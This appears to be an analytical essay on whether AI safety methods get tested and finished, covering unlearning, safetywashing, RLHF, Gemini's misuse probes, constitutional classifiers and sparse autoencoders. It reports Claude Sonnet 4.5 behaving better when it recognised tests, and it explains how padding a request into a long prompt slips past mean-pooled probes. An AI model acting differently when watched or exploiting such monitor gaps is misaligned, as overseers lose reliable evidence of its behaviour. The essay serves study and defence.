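Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget something, such as private information or dangerous biology, without harming the rest of its knowledge. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich demonstrated one by making a model appear to forget the Harry Potter books. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) re-tested that model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. It still did well on the original measure of forgetting, but it answered questions about the books roughly as well as before unlearning. It had also lost some knowledge of related subjects it was supposed to keep.

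In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. This suggests that the methods mostly hid information instead of removing it. Hiding it might be enough for a company that keeps its model's weights private, but probably not for one that lets anyone download them.

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found that simple baselines such as prompts and filters could achieve results comparable to those of fine-tuning a model to forget. If existing benchmarks can't distinguish a model that has forgotten something from one with a filter in front of it, a good score on them is weak evidence of forgetting.

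Researchers have also re-tested many published defences against deliberate misuse, and many, including some from leading conferences, failed under stronger evaluation. *Position* describes a related case from privacy research. In 2022, ICML gave one of its top awards to a paper that claimed a way of condensing training data would protect people's privacy. Critics replied that the technique gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that a standard method was better.

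Defences probably get more hostile testing than other safety methods, because a researcher can publish a successful attack. The high failure rate might partly reflect how hard researchers have looked for flaws. But a company can expect attackers to look just as hard, so it is right to judge a defence by whether it survives such testing. Many of these methods had flaws that more engineering alone would not have fixed, and their record is fairly good evidence for the merits view.

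### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A method can also do well on every repeat test because the test measures the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether scores on safety benchmarks simply rise as models become more capable. For dozens of models, they combined each model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then measured how closely these scores correlated with the models' safety scores.

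Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others, such as tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not. In some cases, such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), the result depended on the measure used. One common calibration measure rose with capability, largely because it also rewards correct answers, while another was much less closely related to capability.

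If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in scores between models. A company could present a larger model's higher score as progress on safety even if it had done no safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and recommend that safety researchers focus on properties that do not improve automatically with capability.

A benchmark can correlate strongly with capability and still be relevant to safety. If a more capable model gives less false medical advice, people benefit whatever the reason. Some remaining risks also get worse as capability rises, so a correlation among today's models may not last.

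The criticism matters less for a careful test of a single technique. If a team tests the same model with and without its method, both versions start with the same general ability, and the team can check whether the method changes that ability. The problem is greater when people compare this year's models with last year's and credit safety research for any improvement. Even an accurate and repeatable score would then be little evidence of whether any published safety method had worked.

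### Which results get a second test

Researchers are more likely to spend months re-testing a result if they already doubt it. Suppose that 20% of published results are wrong, and that researchers are four times as likely to re-test a wrong result as a correct one. Then half of all re-tests would find an error.

When published methods are tested again, surprising failures are easier to publish than reassuring successes, but some failures also go unpublished. *Position* mentions a researcher who found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher posted this on social media but never wrote a paper, believing the research community would not value one.

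The bias can also run in the other direction. Raff chose papers that interested him, often because their methods seemed useful enough to add to a software library, and such papers may be better than average. Companies probably re-test the methods they want to use, and may not publish the results. Famous papers also get checked more, and it isn't obvious whether they are more or less reliable than obscure ones.

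The best way to avoid selection bias is to choose which papers to test before knowing anything about their results. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues came close to this by searching whole conference proceedings, and the methods they tested still performed poorly, so selection can't explain all of the failures. But they studied only recommender systems, which are one small field, and they couldn't test many of the papers because code or data was missing.

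Nobody seems to have done the same for safety methods. Navaie's larger study will sample alignment papers at random, but it will only count the checks they report, not run new ones. To test the novelty argument better, researchers could take a random sample of safety techniques that were abandoned after one or two papers, compare each with a well-tuned baseline, and see how many were worth finishing.

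## Safety techniques that companies put to use

Companies have described in some detail how they finished a few of the safety methods they now use, including RLHF, activation probes and constitutional classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers). The papers on these three show who did the reliability work, roughly what it cost, and whether the method was in use before it appeared at a conference. Because all three succeeded, they can't show how many good methods were never finished. But if the novelty argument is right, somebody must have had an unusual reason to finish these.

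### RLHF, from video games to paying customers

RLHF in its modern form began in 2017 as a first demonstration on games and simulated robots, and no product depended on it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain showed people pairs of short clips of a system at work and asked which clip was better. A second network learned to score behaviour in a way that predicted people's answers, and the system trained to earn high scores. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours.

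Applying the idea to language was harder. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used human feedback to train a model to summarise text. The labellers who compared the summaries liked ones that copied sentences from the original, and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. So the model learned to write summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues dealt with disagreement between labellers and researchers largely by managing the labellers better. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, sent out comparisons in large batches, and kept checking whether labellers and researchers agreed. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The team collected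 64,832 comparisons.

From these comparisons, the team trained a reward model, which gives each summary a score r. The gap between two scores determines how likely a labeller is to prefer summary A to summary B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Reinforcement learning then pushes the summarising model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point:

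R = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to a summary, p_old is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a summary ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that was not in the reward model's training data and that the reward model scored too highly.

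People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from length, since the models had learned to write longer summaries. But after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

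NeurIPS published its reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). One reviewer saw "very little novelty" in it from a machine learning point of view. Another wrote that it "essentially presents nothing 'novel'" but didn't consider this a dealbreaker, because the results were significant and other researchers would want the data. A third, who found the paper badly organised and its improvements over earlier work from 2019 vague, raised the score from 2 to 6 after reading the authors' reply. These reviewers supported the paper despite its lack of novelty, which is some evidence against the claim that reviewers won't accept careful work on an old method.

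This is only one paper, though, and it had more computing power behind it than most reliability studies have. Training the larger model against human preferences took 320 GPU-days, which the second reviewer thought was out of reach for many researchers. A university team with the same idea and a tenth of the budget might have had weaker results, and reviewers might have been less forgiving.

OpenAI next applied the method to GPT-3, its main language model. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe it, the training had three steps:

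1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so this was much faster than judging pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to score well on another 31,000 prompts, all from OpenAI's customers.

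Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%).

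InstructGPT's record on safety in the narrower sense was mixed. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but no less without that instruction. It did no better on two tests of bias, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It usually did what the user asked, even if that could cause harm. The improvement customers could see was therefore mainly in usefulness, as the company-needs view would predict.

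The method also took little extra computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, so RLHF added less than 2%. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does a million billion operations a second.) The contractors' pay was an additional expense.

RLHF initially made the model worse at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues, who finished the method, reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in, though the model still lagged on a few tasks, including translation. They call such a loss an "alignment tax" and warn that companies may not adopt a method that causes a large one. This warning is close to the company-needs view.

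OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021, tested the models with customers for more than a year, and made them the default on January 27, 2022, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product. Fortune (2022) reported that customers in the trial much preferred InstructGPT, although it did slightly worse on some academic tests. The paper appeared at NeurIPS at the end of 2022, nearly two years after the first deployment, so its acceptance can't have influenced OpenAI's decision to deploy the models.

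However, OpenAI did not train the models that customers used exactly as the paper describes. In a footnote, it calls the training method for the deployed versions "similar but slightly different". Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that one of these models, davinci-002, learned by imitating human-written answers and highly rated answers from other models. Only its successor, davinci-003, used reinforcement learning against a reward model. So at least some of InstructGPT's early success came from a simpler use of human feedback, without the reinforcement learning against a reward model that had made the 2017 paper new.

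Companies still use RLHF in 2026, but they no longer rely on it alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of the first line of defence against misuse, along with Constitutional AI, a related method in which AI raters supply feedback. The paper adds that neither method is robust enough to prevent all misuse, so companies also put separate filters around their models.

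Novelty probably helped at the start, since the 2017 paper gave other researchers something to build on, but it seems to have mattered little after that. Over the next five years, most of the work went into larger models, better data and more reliable labellers, and some of the method's inventors stayed to do it. Paul Christiano co-wrote all three papers, and Jan Leike co-wrote the first and last. They could keep working on the method after its first demonstration because OpenAI paid for the dull work and expected to use the result.

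### How probes got into Gemini

Activation probes took longer to come into use. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a way to find out what information a network's layers contain. For most of the following decade, there were no widely used chatbots for probes to guard, so most of the delay was not due to neglect.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial examples to detect conversations that might lead to serious harm. The probes also worked on varied real data, and performed about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models. They needed roughly a million times less computing because the monitored model had already done most of the computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggested using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive monitor,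 and released their data and code.

This was a promising prototype, like the imaginary weapons probe. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried to build a probe that would detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini. Such requests are difficult to identify because a criminal and a security engineer may ask very similar questions. They found that a probe trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones.

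The failure comes from how a probe combines its scores. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a linear probe gives each token a score. Mean pooling takes the average of these scores:

score = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

Here x_j is the model's internal state at token j, w is the list of the probe's learned weights, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that ten tokens in a prompt are about an attack and score +5, that every other token scores −1, and that the probe flags any prompt with a positive mean score. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the mean is +2, and the probe flags it. If somebody pastes the same request into a document of 10,000 tokens, the mean falls to about −0.99, and the probe misses it. With these numbers, the probe misses the request in any prompt of 60 tokens or more.

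Taking the maximum score, which is +5 in both prompts, avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a stray score of +5, the probe will wrongly flag 0.02% of harmless prompts with 20 tokens, about 10% of those with 10,000, and practically all of those with 900,000. Kramár and colleagues' long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

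The Google team chose a compromise probe that averages the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. One stray +5 among nine scores of −1 averages −0.4, which doesn't trigger the probe, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring +5, average +5 in a prompt of any length. False alarms are still possible, because two stray tokens in the same run would average +0.2. McKenzie and colleagues had introduced this use of short runs, and the Google team combined it with a probe that learns which tokens should get more weight.

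The table shows some of the results. In the overall error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
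| The maximum-based probe with most false alarms | 0% | 82.1% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Chosen probe, best run of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

A team that tested only short prompts would probably not have noticed the problem with the mean. Kramár and colleagues also trained each design with 100 random seeds, and found that the choice of design mattered about 13 times as much as the choice of seed. Their main result is therefore much less likely to be due to luck than results from the comparisons with five or fewer seeds that were normal in reinforcement learning.

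Training a probe on long prompts instead gave a slightly lower error of 2.4%, but it cost 22 times as much because the internal states for a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, try about 2,500 designs. The best did about as well as the design people had chosen. If AI systems can do more of this work, reliability studies may become cheaper, although the researchers still had to build the tests and check that AlphaEvolve was not exploiting flaws in them.

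Google's version of the first-filter idea uses two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. When the probe deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. Such a combination can cost about a fiftieth as much as having Flash read everything. This is less than the 8% deferral rate would suggest, perhaps because the deferred prompts were shorter than average. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

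The probes still have serious weaknesses. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques make little difference against attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied only what users send to Gemini, not its replies. Where a safeguard has to work almost every time, a probe like this is useful only as one layer among several.

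In this case too, Google had put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses before the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper has seven authors, who thank 15 people on another Google team for their work on getting probes into production. They don't say how many hours anyone worked, but deployment evidently needed more than a good design and a few researchers.

The reward for novelty mostly helped in this case. AxBench had already found that simple probes detect concepts better than sparse autoencoders, so the basic method did not need replacing. But the standard way of combining scores failed on long prompts, and the fix was a new design based directly on a recent academic prototype. Testing the old method properly led to something new enough to publish, as in Stewart and Plotkin's model. It also helped that Google had a product to protect and so paid for the tests and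 engineering.

### Constitutional classifiers and the cost of a wrong refusal

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are language models trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is not. For example, it might permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. Another language model uses the list to write thousands of examples of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from them. In the original version, one classifier checked what the user sent, and another checked the reply as the main model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

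Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Constitutional Classifiers* that, besides stopping attacks, the filters had to be fast and cheap to run, let replies continue to appear word by word, and rarely block legitimate users. The work was part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards its more capable models need. Anthropic therefore had a reason to finish the method even if no conference would accept a paper about it.

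The prototype was secure but unusable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and paid out $95,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The tests also revealed that the surrounding software could let through up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged a problem, a fault that studying the classifier alone would not have revealed.

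Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version of the classifiers from a smaller model, with more training data and a longer list of permitted subjects. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers.

The drop from 44% to 0.38% overstates the improvement because the prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the improved version covered only chemical ones. With the prototype's original rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38% also comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and people who asked about chemistry were more likely to get one.

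Such small rates matter because nearly all requests are harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests blocks 1,000 in every million. The next table shows the same calculation for Anthropic's systems, assuming that every refusal was a mistake. This slightly overstates the problem, since some refused requests were presumably dangerous.

| Refusal rate | Wrong refusals per million harmless requests |
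|---|---|
| 44% (prototype) | 440,000 |
| 1.74% (improved method, original rules) | 17,400 |
| 0.38% (improved method, chemical weapons only) | 3,800 |
| 0.1% (the example above) | 1,000 |
| 0.05% (2026 successor) | 500 |

If 100 in a million requests are real weapons requests, as in the earlier probe example, a filter that wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless requests will be wrong in about 91% of its refusals. At a rate of 0.05%, about 83% of its refusals will be wrong. A company can probably accept that if the total number is small, but a researcher who reported only the share of attacks blocked would have left out the rate of wrong refusals, which determines whether the filter is usable.

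A year later, in the successor paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two original classifiers with one that checks both sides of the conversation. The new classifier was more secure but used 50% more compute. To run it less often, they first put a smaller classifier in front of it, then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of real traffic refused |
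|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 go to the classifier and 500 are refused. If the system relied on the probe alone at the same threshold, it would refuse all 55,000. But the probe takes very little computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, it needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small language model needs about eight billion.

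Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute, down from 23.7%, and that wrongful refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the more recent version of the old system in the paper's table, refusals fell by only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one. Anthropic in effect accepted slightly more refusals in return for a system that needed an eighth of the compute, which is a product decision rather than a scientific one.

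The evidence that the final system is more secure is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the system that used a small classifier first, that chance would be about 48%. The rules for testers also changed between systems, so small differences in these rates mean little.

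The order of publication and use changed between the two papers. When Sharma and colleagues wrote theirs, Claude usually ran without classifiers, so publication came first. By January 2026, Kramár and colleagues could describe filters of this general kind as standard for leading models. Anthropic tested the successor on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores live traffic without affecting the replies. It released *Constitutional Classifiers++* the following month, and the paper later appeared at ICLR 2026.

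Anthropic's staff did nearly all the work apart from the attacks. The second paper credits 14 of its 29 authors with building infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. Google's production engineers got an acknowledgement rather than authorship for similar work. The difference could matter to an engineer who might want a research job later.

Novelty seems to have had little effect on whether Anthropic finished the classifiers. The company had made a commitment, and it had to keep working because the prototype had a 44% refusal rate. Academic work did help reduce the compute needed to run the successor, whose probe is trained with a method closely related to one from McKenzie and colleagues. ICLR also accepted a paper whose main achievement was reducing the compute needed to run an existing safeguard, though the paper contained enough new technique that reviewers didn't have to choose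 between novelty and usefulness.

### Probes for everyone else

Google and Anthropic could finish their probes because they had real traffic, engineers and control over the software that runs their models. Other companies have had more trouble. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) lists three problems that still prevent wide adoption of probes. Probes do not distinguish attack from defence in cybersecurity accurately enough. They must also flag a harmful reply while there is still time to stop it. Checking every token is practical only if the probe is part of the software that runs the model.

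According to *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), existing tools for reading a model's internal states suit offline research but do not work inside the programs that handle live traffic. Khatri, who works at a company called Wrynx, released a free software library to fill the gap. It can stop a reply before the next token, or run a probe on the side so that users don't have to wait. The operator also has to choose whether to allow or block a request when the probe doesn't return a result in time, a choice that doesn't arise when a researcher tests a probe on saved conversations.

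Khatri may overstate the gap a little, since people who sell or promote a tool have a reason to emphasise the need for it. Still, that description of the gap came ten months after Google announced its deployment and nearly a year after McKenzie and colleagues presented their prototype at NeurIPS. The novelty argument depends partly on the claim that nobody does the reliability work. This claim is wrong about the largest AI companies, at least for methods they want, but it looks more plausible for smaller companies, which have to use whatever others have finished and made public.

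## Safety techniques that were dropped or never used

Methods that companies dropped or didn't use can help show whether good methods go unfinished. Four have well-documented histories: sparse autoencoders, text watermarks, debate between AI models, and a classifier that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried to make almost infallible. All four attracted a lot of attention. A method forgotten after one paper would be better evidence for the novelty argument, but it would be much harder to find out why nobody used it.

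### What sparse autoencoders were for

A language model's internal state at each token is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Interpretability researchers first hoped to understand networks one neuron, or computing unit, at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one image model, the same neuron responded to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. If that were true, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study them.

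A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do the unpacking. It turns the model's state x into a much longer list of features h, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, give the standard version:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x̂ is the rebuilt state, the W and b terms are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

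L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state, and the second is the total strength of the active features multiplied by λ. Suppose turning on one feature at strength 2 would reduce the error by 3. If λ is 1, the feature adds 2 to the second term, so turning it on lowers the sum. If λ is 2, it would add 4 and raise the sum, so it stays off. A higher λ therefore leaves fewer features active, and researchers hope each one will match an idea a person can name. Wang and colleagues' autoencoders had about 16,000 features each, with roughly 50 to 820 active on a typical token.

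An autoencoder could help with safety. If one of its features stood for deception, a company could monitor that feature or turn it down. The company wouldn't need labelled examples to train the autoencoder, and the list of features might reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Researchers had published many sparse autoencoders by 2025 but had rarely compared them with simpler tools on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and other interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. This task is nearly the same as the hypothetical weapons probe's.

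They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others with a deliberate distribution shift. The test examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks absent from training. Some harmless prompts also looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters without carrying it out.

The team expected sparse autoencoders to do best on the shifted examples. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the model's state, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features seemed more likely to detect harmful intent.

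The linear probe generalized better than the autoencoder features. It was nearly perfect on both sets, and on the shifted examples a random harmful prompt had about a 99.9% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse on the shifted examples. The original autoencoders had not been trained on real chat responses, so the team tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

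Some of the gap came from information lost in the autoencoders. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt states instead of the original ones, its score hardly changed on the training data but fell by 0.048 on the shifted examples, or by 0.039 with a tuned autoencoder. A drop of 0.048 means that the probe would rank a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about one time in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the original probe.

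The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped clean the data. One of their most useful features detected question marks. All the questions in the dataset were harmless, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed this problem, which also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoders had learned the right concepts badly or whether Gemma has no simple concept of harmful intent.

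The Google DeepMind team did not consider this one result a good enough reason to change direction. But other teams had also found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at steering, unlearning and other kinds of probing, so the team cut back its research on them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains the decision more fully. During 2024, the team had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's states with a given number of active features. These scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant for any practical use. The team now regards relying on them as a serious tactical mistake. It still thinks the technique is useful, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

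Later evidence suggests that making features easier to interpret would not have fixed the problem either. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three models and found only a weak link between how interpretable the features were and how well they steered a model. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then found a better way to choose features, which improved steering by 53% over the best previous method of this kind, and the link with interpretability disappeared among the features chosen this way.

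The history so far partly fits the novelty argument. A new autoencoder with a better score makes a straightforward paper, while a fair test against a linear probe may leave researchers with nothing to promote. But sparse autoencoders did poorly in the fair tests. If researchers had run those tests two years earlier, companies would have had a reason to ignore the method sooner, at least for detecting harmful requests.

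### Why one negative result became a paper

Smith and colleagues published their findings in an online post because they did not consider them "a good fit for turning into a paper", but they didn't explain why. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported very similar negative results and was published at ICML, a leading conference, so the decision to publish only a post is weak evidence that conferences don't want negative results. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

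The published study was much broader. Its two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they used 113 datasets and four difficult conditions: very little data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and distribution shift. For each dataset, they picked the best ordinary method on one set of examples and measured its score on another. Then they repeated the process with sparse autoencoder probes added to the choices, and found no consistent gain from having them available.

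Several of Subhash and Josh's early successes with autoencoder probes disappeared when they improved the baselines. For instance, the probes beat ordinary methods in only 2.2% of comparisons when both used only the last token of a text. This rose to 19.6% when the probes could use every token but the ordinary methods were still limited to the last one. After the researchers gave the ordinary methods a way to use the other tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. A team in a hurry could easily have stopped at 19.6% and published a positive result. Subhash and Josh had wanted the autoencoders to win, which makes their negative conclusion more convincing.

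One reader of their post objected that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison, because the study read every concept from the same layer of the model, although some concepts might be clearer in other layers. An ordinary probe can make up for a poor choice of layer by combining many weak clues, but a probe that uses only a few autoencoder features can't. Someone replied that this did favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made much difference. Another reply included a concession that the results provide little evidence about using autoencoders to discover features nobody was looking for.

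The negative results also helped redirect researchers' work. János Kramár, of the Google DeepMind team, and Joshua Engels, who co-led the ICML study, later became first and second authors on the paper about Gemini's probes. Subhash Kantamneni later helped develop a different tool at Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents this tool, in which one copy of a model is trained to describe an internal state in words and another is trained to rebuild the state from the description. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal states indicated that it was being tested, although its written answers didn't mention this.

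### Did anyone need to unpack the neurons?

Sparse autoencoders still have uses in research. Google DeepMind's team recommends them for finding unexpected things inside a model, such as a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a new variant, which suggests some people there still find the technique valuable. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has instead retired its public demo and programming interface for the technique, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

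In at least one important audit, a method much simpler than sparse autoencoders was enough. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misbehaviour by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's internal states. The rate of misbehaviour then rose from 0% to about 8%. Google DeepMind points out that sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

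In October 2026, Cammarata raised a more basic objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can study most neurons directly, without unpacking them first. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends a lot on what counts as one job.

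The essay also describes a failure to replicate an important result. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a group of neurons in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog detectors, and presented it as an example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and knows of no published second example with the right structure. If Cammarata is right, a few months spent looking for more examples in 2020 might have kept the field from building much of its later work on a mistake. This supports the novelty argument better than any of the tests of sparse autoencoders.

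Not all researchers accept Cammarata's account. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata and others at Goodfire have since published measurements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would respond to a passage, but this was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text.

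*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) re-tested part of this within three weeks. It measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token. Whether that counts as "clean" depends on whether a researcher cares more about the share of neurons or the number someone would have to read.

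Work at Anthropic gives Cammarata some support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) had already reported that neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. These results make the autoencoders look less necessary, since a company has to train a new one for each model, while the neurons are already part of the model.

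For a company that only wants to catch harmful requests, though, the choice of technique hardly changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders failed at this task because they also performed worse than probes, and their cost was a further disadvantage.

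Companies are still interested in the underlying science. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. At Anthropic, the interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely towards research that could help with safety now or within 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less than it used to. This shift in priorities is what we would expect on the company-needs view.

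### Text watermarks at Google and OpenAI

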